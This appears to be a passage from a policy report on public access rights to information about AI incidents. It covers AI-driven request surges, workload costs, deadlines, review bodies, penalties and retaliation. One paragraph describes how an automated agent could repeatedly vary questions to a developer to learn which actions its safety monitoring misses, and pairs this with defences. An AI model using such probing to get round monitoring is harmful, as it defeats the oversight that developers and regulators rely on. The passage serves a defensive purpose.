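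In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), the Court held that even a first request can be excessive. The company has to show that the person made the request to create artificial grounds for a claim, not to learn how their data was used or check that the use was lawful. Public information about the person's conduct towards other companies can serve as evidence. The Court also held that people can claim compensation for a breach of their right of access, but only if they prove actual damage. It left the referring court in Arnsberg, Germany, to apply these rules to the facts. *When access requests become abusive*, an article on the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen, predicts that companies will find the threshold hard to meet.

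This is a test for abuse, not a purpose test. MediaLaws' *Can the right of access be abused* argues that people should read the ruling together with *FT v DW*, in which a dental patient was entitled to their records even for a malpractice claim. By the same reasoning, a law firm that asked a developer about a real breach in order to sue over it would not be abusing the right, but someone who provoked a chatbot into breaking a rule and then demanded its incident records to support a claim might be.

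### What AI has done to requests

In May 2026 the ICO reported in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* that AI-generated requests were increasing in volume and complexity. Other regulators have noticed the same trend. It is easier to show that requests have become longer and more confusing than to show how many extra requests AI has caused.

The widest survey is *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026). It covered about 2,300 government services in 12 countries, from courts to benefits offices, and found 84 surges in demand that officials or other reliable sources blamed on AI. About 60% involved more requests, 90% involved longer or more complex ones, and half involved both. In nearly all of them, people had used AI to write text and done everything else themselves. The researchers don't claim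 that AI caused the surges, some of which began before ChatGPT appeared. Their method was also more likely to detect an increase in complexity than in volume, because officials can recognise AI prose more easily than they can explain a rise in numbers.

British figures show how hard it is to separate the causes of rising request numbers. Central government received a record 94,526 requests in 2025, according to Markson (2026), *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests*. Requests to the main departments rose by 21% to 46,545, and Rosenbaum (2026), in *Asking for more*, thinks AI was probably one reason. In the first quarter of 2026, the total was 10% lower than a year earlier. The fall came from the National Archives, which had been receiving requests for old military records, while requests to departments rose by about 2%. AI use has hardly shrunk since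 2025, so this small rise does not suggest a runaway increase.

*Freedom of Information in the news* (Miller, 2026) reports an ICO poll which found that about 12% of people had made a request because an AI tool suggested it. If that means 12% of British adults, it is more than six million people, which is hard to believe. The poll is better evidence that chatbots suggest requests than of how many people follow the suggestion. Warren Seddon, the ICO's director for freedom of information, told MPs he could not say definitively that AI had caused the steep rise in complaints to his office.

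In Scotland, appeals rose from 593 to 1,084 in a year, while requests rose by only 13%. MFMac's *FOI and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that two people sent the commissioner 120 appeals in two months, all generated by AI. These would account for about a quarter of the year's increase. A few people using AI can therefore badly burden a small office, even if most requesters behave as they did before.

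For its *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026), a subcommittee of the US federal FOIA Advisory Committee surveyed 193 people who handle requests. Some 46% had received requests they thought were AI-generated, and half didn't know whether they had. Most of those who had received them estimated that they made up 10% or less of all requests. They relied on clues such as odd legal citations, or dozens of requests arriving within minutes. But according to the report, ordinary scripts could send requests that quickly long before AI could write them. Staff cuts also make it harder to judge AI's effect on backlogs. The Department of Education lost 54% of its FOIA staff, and backlogs across federal agencies grew by 27%.

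Commercial use is the largest documented source of bulk requests. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026) summarises an investigation into start-ups that collect government records and turn them into sales leads. Two companies, SmartProcure and Pursuit, each send about 180,000 requests a year, and a third, NationGraph, says it sends 10,000 a day. The town clerk of Panton, Vermont, which has 660 residents, compared answering such requests to doing unpaid research at taxpayers' expense. According to the same investigation, David Cuillier of the University of Florida estimated that AI had helped to write 29% of the requests that the Department of Education received in July. Before 2025 the share had been close to zero.

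Requests have become more complicated in many places, and commercial firms and a few prolific individuals send many more of them. It is uncertain how much AI has increased the number of ordinary people making requests. But more requests don't have to cause delays. New Zealand's public bodies completed a record 44,431 requests in the first half of 2026 and answered 98.4% on time, according to the country's Public Service Commission (2026).

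AI also helps people who have a good reason to ask. The Scottish Information Commissioner's *Using AI to make FOI requests* acknowledges that AI can make requests clearer. Beckett (2026), in *When AI meets weaponized incompetence*, describes building an agent to file requests with the European Commission after finding that the Commission often ignored requests for months. A requester with an agent can meet every deadline and appeal every refusal, which might do more to enforce the rules than to abuse them.

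### How regulators and legislators have responded

The ICO's main advice is that authorities can deal with AI-written requests under existing law. *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that using AI does not in itself make a request invalid, even if the request cites cases that don't exist. Officials can correct the mistakes, ask what the person wants and apply the cost limit. They can consider refusing under section 14 if a person, or a group running a campaign, uses AI to send repeated requests or disrupt officials' work. If officials suspect that a bot is sending requests with no person involved, they can check whether the request includes a real name and address, as the Act requires.

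Some governments want tighter limits on requests. According to Newsroom America, several US states have passed laws that make requests easier to refuse. Schmitz and colleagues note that Australia has considered bringing back fees. In March the *Financial Times* reported that the British government might lower the cost ceiling, citing rising numbers of requests, tight budgets and national security, according to mySociety's *The growing case to protect FOI* (2026). The charity argues that this would reduce transparency without saving authorities much work. Ministers could make the change by regulation, without a vote in Parliament. In April a minister told the House of Lords only that any change would be subject to parliamentary scrutiny, according to Parallel Parliament's *Freedom of Information* (2026).

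Schmitz and colleagues expect measures such as fees and rate limits to stop most surges but to disadvantage poorer people and those less comfortable online. They recommend that governments prepare earlier, including by using digital identity checks. These checks would make it easier to limit requests per person, but they conflict with the case for hiding requesters' names from officials. A portal could satisfy both aims by verifying that a requester is a real person and giving the developer or regulator only a reference number. Staff could count requests from each number and combine related ones, but could not look the person up.

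### Rivals, foreign states, campaigns and probing

A rival developer's request would rarely be vexatious, because it would have a serious purpose and probably a competent author. The rival could also afford any reasonable fee, so only the commercial exemption would protect the information.

Foreign intelligence services pose a similar problem. *News organisations protest Labour plans to curb Freedom of Information* (Guido Fawkes, 2026) dismisses as spurious a *Financial Times* story that China was using British freedom of information requests to gather intelligence. Whether or not the story is true, a foreign state can easily find a local person to ask on its behalf, which gets around rules like the US ban on foreign governments using FOIA at intelligence agencies.

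Campaigns are harder to judge. CJR's *Too many FOIA requests, too little transparency* describes automated systems, funded by right-wing donors, that flood federal offices and delay journalists' requests. A similar campaign could overwhelm the office that answers questions about AI incidents, perhaps on behalf of a company that wants delays. But thousands of similar requests after a breach may come from worried customers whose chatbots suggested the same wording. Refusing them all as a campaign would punish people for using the same tool. The office could instead publish one answer and send everyone the link.

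Automated probing is the misuse most specific to AI. An agent could ask whether a developer's monitoring has ever flagged a certain action, then change one detail and ask again, hundreds of times. Each question costs little to answer, so the cost ceiling doesn't apply until somebody links them. The answers would gradually show which actions the monitoring misses. Even refusals could reveal this if the developer refused only when the true answer was yes. British authorities can avoid this by refusing to confirm or deny that they hold information, if confirming it would reveal something exempt. A developer could also answer with quarterly figures for broad categories of action, so that anyone who asked again before the next update would get the same number.

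### An illustration of the workload

Suppose a regulator receives 10,000 requests a year and spends 18 hours on each, the British limit for bodies outside central government. That comes to 180,000 hours, or 110 full-time employees working about 1,640 hours a year each. At the statutory £25 an hour, the work would cost £4.5 million. The table shows how the result changes with different assumptions. It is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody has run such a system for AI.

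| Assumptions | Hours a year | Full-time staff | Cost at £25 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 requests, 18 hours each | 180,000 | 110 | £4.5 million |
| 10,000 requests, 6 hours each | 60,000 | 37 | £1.5 million |
| 10,000 requests, 18 hours each plus 6 for redaction | 240,000 | 146 | £6.0 million |
| 50,000 requests, 6 hours each | 300,000 | 183 | £7.5 million |
| 10,000 requests, half of them answered in 30 minutes from earlier published answers, the rest in 18 hours | 92,500 | 56 | £2.3 million |
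| 50,000 requests, four-fifths of them answered in 30 minutes from earlier published answers, the rest in 6 hours | 80,000 | 49 | £2.0 million |

The first row's hours are probably too high. British departments refused about 11% of requests on cost grounds in early 2026, so most of the others presumably fell below the ceiling, many of them well below it. The row's hourly rate is certainly too low. Chautauqua County in New York wanted $105,982 for one extra paralegal to handle requests that it blamed on AI, according to Observer Today's *County says AI creating overload of FOIL requests* (2026). That is roughly twice what the post would cost at £25 an hour. Engineers who can read a model's logs cost more, and at £100 an hour the first row comes to £18 million.

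Nobody knows how many requests there would be. Ten thousand is about 11 times what an average New Zealand agency handles in a year, but NationGraph claims to send that many in a day. If numbers grow, publication matters more than the ceiling, as the last two rows show. With 50,000 requests, reusing answers cuts the work by almost three-quarters, because after a breach most people ask the same few things. Under British law, an authority can already refuse to supply information that people can reasonably get elsewhere. Government bodies recorded 728 refusals on this ground in the first quarter of 2026.

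The saving depends on answers that other people can use, so staff would have to write them for a general reader, date them and make them searchable. Someone would also have to check that each new question matched an old one. AI could do much of that matching, but it could also produce any number of variations on the same question, so the half-hour in the table may be optimistic for a determined sender.

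These sums are small for a large developer. The £4.5 million baseline is roughly $6 million, a little over 1% of the $500 million revenue above which California imposes its extra duties. A small frontier developer or an emergency management agency would find it harder to afford. A law could let them answer fewer requests in full, or fund a shared office through a levy on large developers.

### Whether these tools can replace a standing gate

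Other controls can probably manage the workload without an eligibility test. Cost ceilings and the combining of related requests limit how much time any one person can demand, and published answers limit the work that popular questions create. An eligibility test would not limit the workload reliably. After a breach that exposed a million accounts, a million people could show that it affected them, and each could have a chatbot write the request. Checking eligibility also takes time. At one hour per request, it would add 10,000 hours to the baseline, or about six more staff, before anyone had looked for an answer.

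Requiring accreditation would keep the number of requests down, because a regulator could accredit 50 organisations and ignore everyone else, but it would also shut out people who had done nothing wrong. Schmitz and colleagues found that surges in requests had so far caused only moderate strain, and that governments' responses, where they had made any, seemed to work. On that evidence, it would be hard to justify excluding the public in advance when a law could let an office impose temporary limits during a surge.

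These tools don't make dangerous answers safe to release. A polite, first-time request for working attack code that is inexpensive to answer passes every test in the first table, and only a security exemption would justify refusing it. There is therefore still a case for showing such material to vetted people under a duty of confidence, but that doesn't justify making everyone else qualify before they can ask when an incident happened.

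## Whether requests are answered, and who enforces the answer

Limits on misuse protect the people who have to answer requests, but requesters need a deadline for replies, reasons for any refusal and somebody who can overturn it. Evidence on how well existing laws provide these things comes from official statistics, a few field experiments and the complaints of regular requesters.

### Deadlines

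The table gives the deadlines in the main access-to-information laws. The last column applies them to a request made on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. None of these laws covers OpenAI, so the dates are only illustrative.

| Law | Normal deadline | Extension | Answer due to a request of 21 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aarhus Convention | One month | Two months in total for large or complex requests | 21 August, or 21 September |
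| EU institutions (Regulation 1049/2001) | 15 working days from registration | 15 more working days in exceptional cases | 11 August, or 1 September |
| UK Freedom of Information Act | 20 working days | Reasonable extra time to weigh the public interest | 18 August, or later with no fixed limit |
| US Freedom of Information Act | 20 working days | 10 more working days in unusual circumstances | 18 August, or 1 September |

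OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. An answer within any of the normal deadlines would have come sooner, but an answer within any extended deadline could have come later. A Hugging Face customer deciding whether to replace passwords could not have waited for any of these deadlines.

If a United States authority or an EU institution misses the deadline, the requester can treat its silence as a refusal and challenge it straight away. In Britain, the requester can complain to the Information Commissioner, who can order the authority to reply.

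### What the official figures show

The Cabinet Office publishes figures for British central government every quarter. The U.S. Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) contains the latest figures for federal agencies, which cover the year to September 2025.

| Measure | UK central government, January to March 2026 | US federal agencies, year to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
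| Requests received | 20,592 | 1,707,197 |
| Answered on time | 89% | No overall rate in the summary |
| Granted in full | 37% of requests that officials could decide | 9.5% of all processed requests, or 18.9% of those that officials decided on the merits |
| Backlog | 1,602 not yet processed | 339,671 past the legal deadline |
| Overturned on internal appeal | 28% in 2025, in full or in part | No rate in the summary; 32,059 appeals received |

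British departments answered 89% of requests on time in 2024 and 88% in early 2026. Over the same period, the rate for all monitored bodies rose from 76% to 89%, mainly because the National Archives recovered from a surge in requests for old military records. One overloaded office can distort a national average, and a large incident could similarly distort an AI regulator's average.

American agencies are much further behind. Their overdue requests equal about a fifth of a year's intake, and simple requests took an average of 49 days, up from 23 in 2015. Requests rose by 14% in the latest year, while the number of full-time staff handling them fell by the same percentage. Some agencies have looked for ways to drop old requests. In August 2025 the Energy Department told people who had asked before October 2024 to email it if they were still interested, according to Federal News Network's *Veterans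 Affairs sets new record for disability and pension claims processing* (2025). Requesters who had changed jobs or missed the notice could lose requests that the department should already have answered.

Few people challenge a refusal. According to the Cabinet Office, requesters asked for an internal review of 13% of British decisions in 2024 that withheld some or all of the information requested. Reviewers changed the decision in 27% of cases with a known outcome, and finished fewer than half of the reviews within 20 days. Requesters who were still dissatisfied could complain to the Information Commissioner. Of 646 complaints from 2023 with known outcomes, 156 (24%) led to the authority's decision being at least partly overturned.

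These percentages show that a second review often changes the result, even when the same organisation does it. They do not show how many refusals are wrong overall, because people tend to contest the ones that look weakest. Rosenbaum blames the incentives of the officials who handle requests, who fear trouble if they release too much but face little criticism when someone overturns a refusal. An AI developer's staff would have the same incentive and a commercial one too.

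### Why full-grant rates mislead

Campaigners and journalists often judge a freedom of information law by the share of requests that officials grant in full. That share depends heavily on which requests the statistician counts. British bodies granted 5,380 requests in full between January and March 2026, and the same number can yield four different rates:

- 26% of all requests received
- 37% of "resolvable" requests, which leave out those where the body did not hold the information or had to ask what the person meant
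- 44% after also leaving out refusals for cost, vexatiousness or repetition
- 51% after also leaving out requests that nobody had processed yet.

Trends can mislead for the same reason. The Cabinet Office's rate rose from 29% in 2024, the lowest since monitoring began in 2005, to 37% in early 2026, mainly because officials were deciding requests faster. About a quarter of the resolvable requests of 2024 were still awaiting a decision when officials compiled the figures. Among requests that had received a decision, the share granted in full rose only from 39% to 41%.

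The American figures have dropped further. The Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024* (2025) called that year's rate of 12% an all-time low, and the Department of Justice's chart for the following year puts it at 9.5%. But agencies found no records for almost 30% of the requests they processed in 2025. When they decided a request on its merits, they released at least some of the material about 94% of the time.

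Partial release can still be useful. Privacy exemptions made up 61% of the exemptions American agencies cited, and the commercial exemption made up under 1%. Many requesters want their own immigration file, which remains useful after an official removes an employee's name. The European Commission gets more requests about business. According to Hafen, it refused all access in just over 20% of cases in 2024 and gave partial access in 47%. Its most common grounds for withholding were privacy and commercial interests.

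Requests about AI incidents would probably resemble the Commission's caseload more than the American one. Nearly every incident report names staff, and with those names withheld, almost no answer would count as a full grant, even if the developer disclosed everything of interest. A developer could also raise its full-grant rate by reading each question as narrowly as possible. The Scottish Information Commissioner more usefully reports that 85% of Scottish requests produced some or all of the information where the body held it. For AI, a regulator could publish the median time to answer, the number of refusals on each ground and the share that a reviewer changed.

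### Experiments with formal and informal requests

Official statistics cannot show whether a legal right makes anyone more likely to answer, because they include only people who used that right. Ben Worthy, Peter John and Matia Vannoni tested this in *Transparency at the Parish Pump* (2017). They sent requests for information to English parish councils, the lowest tier of local government, randomly assigning each council to receive either an informal request or a formal one under the Freedom of Information Act. The formal request was more than twice as effective.

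Random assignment means that differences between the councils cannot easily explain the gap. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, Peter John, Albert Meijer and Ben Worthy repeated the experiment with Dutch local government in *Do Freedom of Information Laws Increase Transparency of Government?* (2019), and formal requests again did better.

This is the best evidence that legislators would achieve something by turning a polite letter to an AI developer into a legal request. Greg Casar's letters to OpenAI and Anthropic were informal in this sense, and neither company released its logs. But many parish councils have a single part-time clerk, who may answer a formal request out of caution, and a developer with a legal department would be less easily alarmed. The information requested in the experiments was also not sensitive, and they provide little evidence about whether an authority gives a full answer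 when the truth is embarrassing.

In *Dynamic Transparency* (2019), Paul Lagunes and Oscar Pocasangre filed requests with Mexican federal agencies under identities that suggested different degrees of influence, and tested the system again later. The agencies showed no sign of favouring influential people, unlike the Brazilian municipalities described earlier, but they were less responsive in the later round. A right that works well in its first year may therefore need continuing enforcement. Mexico had an independent institute that could order federal bodies to release information, but in 2025 legislators abolished it and moved its work to a government ministry.

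Many private suppliers ignored consumers' questions under laws such as REACH, which is another reason not to rely on the legal duty to answer alone.

### How requests go wrong

Hafen treats long delay as equivalent to refusal. People often need environmental information while a decision is still open, and construction may begin before the documents arrive. Journalists covering a current story have the same problem, as would anyone asking about an AI incident. A customer, for example, wants to know about a breach in time to limit the damage.

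Authorities also interpret the exceptions to disclosing environmental information too broadly. In one Irish case, the government released only some of its records of cabinet discussions on greenhouse gas emissions and argued that the rest were internal communications. The EU's Court of Justice held that the exception for the confidentiality of an authority's proceedings covers only the final stages of its decision-making. Developers could similarly claim that almost everything their staff wrote after an alert counts as internal communications, including the messages in which someone decided not to stop a test.

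Some requests receive incomplete replies with no explanation. In February 2026 Transparency International EU, an anti-corruption group, asked the European Commission about closed meetings on its plans to simplify company reporting rules. The Commission sent partial, redacted information without justifying the gaps and did not answer one part of the request. The group also describes complex procedures and a lack of proactive publication. It is a campaigning organisation giving its own side of a dispute, but a reviewer could easily check the faults it lists against the correspondence.

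Reasons for refusing a request can be of little help if they come late. In a Norwegian case, the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee found it inadequate for an authority to explain a refusal only at a very late stage, because the requester needs the reasons to prepare a challenge.

Authorities can also charge more than people can afford. Moldova's weather service demanded the equivalent of €35,700 from Eco-TIRAS, an association of river protection groups, for data on the flow and quality of one river. In 2021 the Committee held that authorities may charge no more than reasonable material costs, such as copying and postage, and may not pass on the cost of collecting the data. In a Spanish case, it rejected a copying charge of €2.05 a page in a city where shops charged three cents. If an AI law let developers charge for answers, it would need a published list of charges, because a company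 could otherwise bill a student for the engineers' time on the original investigation.

### Who can overturn a refusal

| Review body | Can it order release? | Usual speed | Cost to the requester |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Information Commissioner | Yes, subject to appeal | Months | Free |
| UK First-tier Tribunal | Yes, and it can replace the commissioner's decision | Months more | No fee; each side usually pays its own costs |
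| US federal courts | Yes | Often years | A filing fee of about $400, plus any lawyer; the government may have to pay a successful requester's legal fees |
| EU General Court | No; it can annul a refusal, and the institution must then decide again | Often years | No fee, but the requester must have a lawyer and usually pays the other side's costs after losing |
| European Ombudsman | No | Months, sometimes longer | Free |
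| Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee | No | Years | Free |

Information commissioners offer the best combination of power and cost. Britain's commissioner can demand to see withheld material and issue a binding decision, and if an authority ignores the decision, the High Court can treat that as contempt. But the commissioner cannot fine an authority for a late or wrong answer, and complaints are growing faster than resources. The office received more than 10,000 complaints in 2025–26, over 40% more than the year before, according to Local Government Lawyer. Scotland's commissioner, David Hamilton, has said that his small team cannot provide adequate oversight without more money.

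The First-tier Tribunal examines a case afresh and can hear evidence in a closed session, without the requester. This lets a public body explain why disclosure would be dangerous without making the information public. The requester has to rely on the tribunal to test evidence they cannot see, although judges try to give them the gist.

American courts have the strongest powers. The agency has to justify its refusal, the judge can read the records in private, and an agency that defies an order risks contempt. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington required agencies to itemise what they withhold and match each item to an exemption, because requesters cannot argue about documents they have never seen. But going to court is expensive, and few members of the public can match the $50.7 million that federal agencies spent on litigation over requests in 2025.

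Before suing, Americans normally appeal within the agency. These appeals took 94 days on average in 2025, and their backlog more than doubled in a year, to 11,652. Requesters can also ask the Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), a federal ombudsman, to mediate with the agency. It handled 6,061 cases and closed 99% within 90 days (OGIS, 2026), but it cannot make an agency release anything.

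The Convention's Compliance Committee follows a non-judicial, consultative procedure. Any member of the public can complain to it, and its independent experts decide whether a country has broken the treaty. They then make recommendations, which the member states consider at their meetings every few years. The Committee cannot order an authority to hand over a document. It took four years to reach its findings in the Moldovan case. A 2019 complaint about Sweden's refusal to release information on the pesticide chlorpyrifos did not produce draft findings until July 2025. After such delays, the original reason for a request has often passed.

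The Committee's findings still influence governments, though slowly. In 2017 the EU would not endorse a finding that its rules on access to the courts broke the Convention, and the member states postponed the matter, but the EU amended its rules in 2021. Transparency International EU alleges that the Commission has more recently stalled decisions, tried to influence the Committee and restricted the treaty's funding. A review body for AI would need a budget that neither developers nor a government it had criticised could easily cut.

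How quickly a refusal is reviewed depends partly on which cases the reviewer puts first. Hafen credits the French commission that reviews refusals with cutting its average delay from 211 days in 2019 to 32 in 2023 by giving priority to environmental cases. The commission's opinions do not bind authorities, but a quick opinion helps a requester decide whether to sue.

### A deadline suited to incidents

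An AI law could set a shorter deadline for simple facts than for records. A developer should be able to say within three working days whether it knows of an incident, when it began, whether it has stopped, and what kinds of systems and data it reached. Companies that must report to New York within 72 hours will have to gather much of this information anyway. The ordinary 20 working days would suit logs, test results and internal reports, with one extension for material that needs heavy redaction.

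Early answers will sometimes be wrong. OpenAI's July announcement explained the agents' motives differently than METR and Redwood Research did in August. The law should require a developer to correct an answer when it learns more, but should not punish an honest mistake. Without that protection, lawyers would probably advise the company to say only that it was still investigating.

A missed deadline should count as a refusal, so that the requester can go to the reviewer immediately. American agencies that miss the deadline for a freedom-of-information request generally lose the right to charge for searching. An AI law could go further and stop late developers from withholding information as commercially confidential. They should still be able to withhold it for security or privacy reasons, because a developer's delay should not expose other people's data, such as a hospital's passwords.

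### Reasons that a requester can challenge

A refusal should name the exemption for each withheld item, describe the harm disclosure would cause without revealing the secret, and explain how to appeal. An itemised list would be impractical for the 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face breach. The developer could group them, such as those with working attack code and those with other people's data, and state how many fall into each group.

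The refusal should also say whether the developer withheld part of the information or had none. A reply that omits a question, as Transparency International EU describes, leaves the requester unable to tell which happened.

### A reviewer able to read the files

No existing review body is an obvious fit. Information commissioners know how to weigh harm against the public interest, but few of their staff could judge whether a log would help an attacker. The EU's AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute have that expertise, but they also hold records themselves, so they would sometimes review their own refusals. The institute also depends on developers' willingness to give it models to test.

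Legislators could give the decision to an information commissioner, who could hire engineers or borrow them from an institute that had no part in the case. The commissioner would need secure premises and the power to search the developer's systems, since a company that chose which pages to send could leave out the important ones. The commissioner should also be able to appoint an independent advocate to argue in closed sessions for release, as British courts already allow in some national security cases.

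The caseload might be modest. British central government received 83,041 freedom of information requests in 2024 and knew of 672 complaints to the commissioner, or about 0.8%. At that rate, 10,000 requests a year to AI developers would produce about 80 cases. Disputes with companies over trade secrets would probably be more frequent, but a specialist team could handle several times that number if it did not share staff with the rest of a busy office. The team would need a fast track for incidents that were still causing harm.

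### Penalties that a large company would notice

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, which a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in in less than an hour. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same company, that would be up to $300 million. The Commission can impose this fine when a developer ignores its request for information or answers misleadingly, but not when the developer ignores a request from a member of the public.

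The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, but actual fines can be far lower. In 2023, after a long delay, Sweden fined Spotify 58 million kronor, or about €5 million. Spotify's revenue the year before had been €11.7 billion. Fines lose much of their deterrent effect when a company can expect a small penalty years later.

Daily penalties suit unanswered requests better than single fines because they grow until the company complies. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can fine a platform up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day that it defies certain decisions. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is about $1.4 million a day. An AI law could apply daily penalties once a reviewer had ordered release and any appeal had failed, and reserve the largest fines for false answers and destroyed records. A late reply to a simple question would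 deserve a much smaller penalty, so that a clerical error could not ruin a small developer.

The law should also let a requester go to court if the reviewer does nothing. The three American state laws on AI incidents rule out private lawsuits over developers' reports, which leaves enforcement to officials with other priorities. The court could be limited to ordering an answer, without awarding damages, so that law firms would have little reason to file requests merely to profit from missed deadlines.

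### Protection from retaliation

Article 3(8) of the Aarhus Convention bans persecuting people for using their rights under it, but still allows courts to order them to pay reasonable costs if they lose a case. In the most serious test of the ban, the Compliance Committee found that Belarus had persecuted campaigners against a nuclear power plant. In August 2021 the Belarusian Supreme Court dissolved Ecohome, an environmental group involved in the dispute. The member states suspended Belarus's special rights under the Convention that October, and Belarus left a year later.

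The Committee had taken years to reach that point, so the member states also created a Special Rapporteur on Environmental Defenders, a post Michel Forst has held since 2022. Forst can ask a government to protect someone at once, before any finding about the treaty.

AI developers can put pressure on people who query them by closing a researcher's account, cutting off a business that relies on their model, or dismissing an employee. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the platform. The company said their data collection broke its privacy rules, and the researchers said Facebook wanted to stop their work. An AI developer could give a similar explanation for cutting off someone who had asked awkward questions, and an outsider would find it hard to prove the real motive.

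During its legal fight with Elon Musk in 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofit groups that had criticised it, including the Midas Project and Encode. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding them and whether Musk was involved. The groups saw the subpoenas as intimidation. Even if a subpoena is justified, a small organisation must spend time and pay legal fees to respond. If a request system showed developers every requester's name, they would know whom to investigate.

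Hiding names through a portal would prevent some of this, but a detailed question can identify the person who asked it. The law should therefore also prohibit retaliation and make it easier to prove. SB 53 already does this for employees who report serious risks: once an employee shows that the report contributed to their punishment, the developer must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. A similar rule could protect requesters who lose an account, a contract or research access after asking a question. The reviewer would need the power to restore access during the case, since a start-up that depends on one developer's model could fail before a court ruled.
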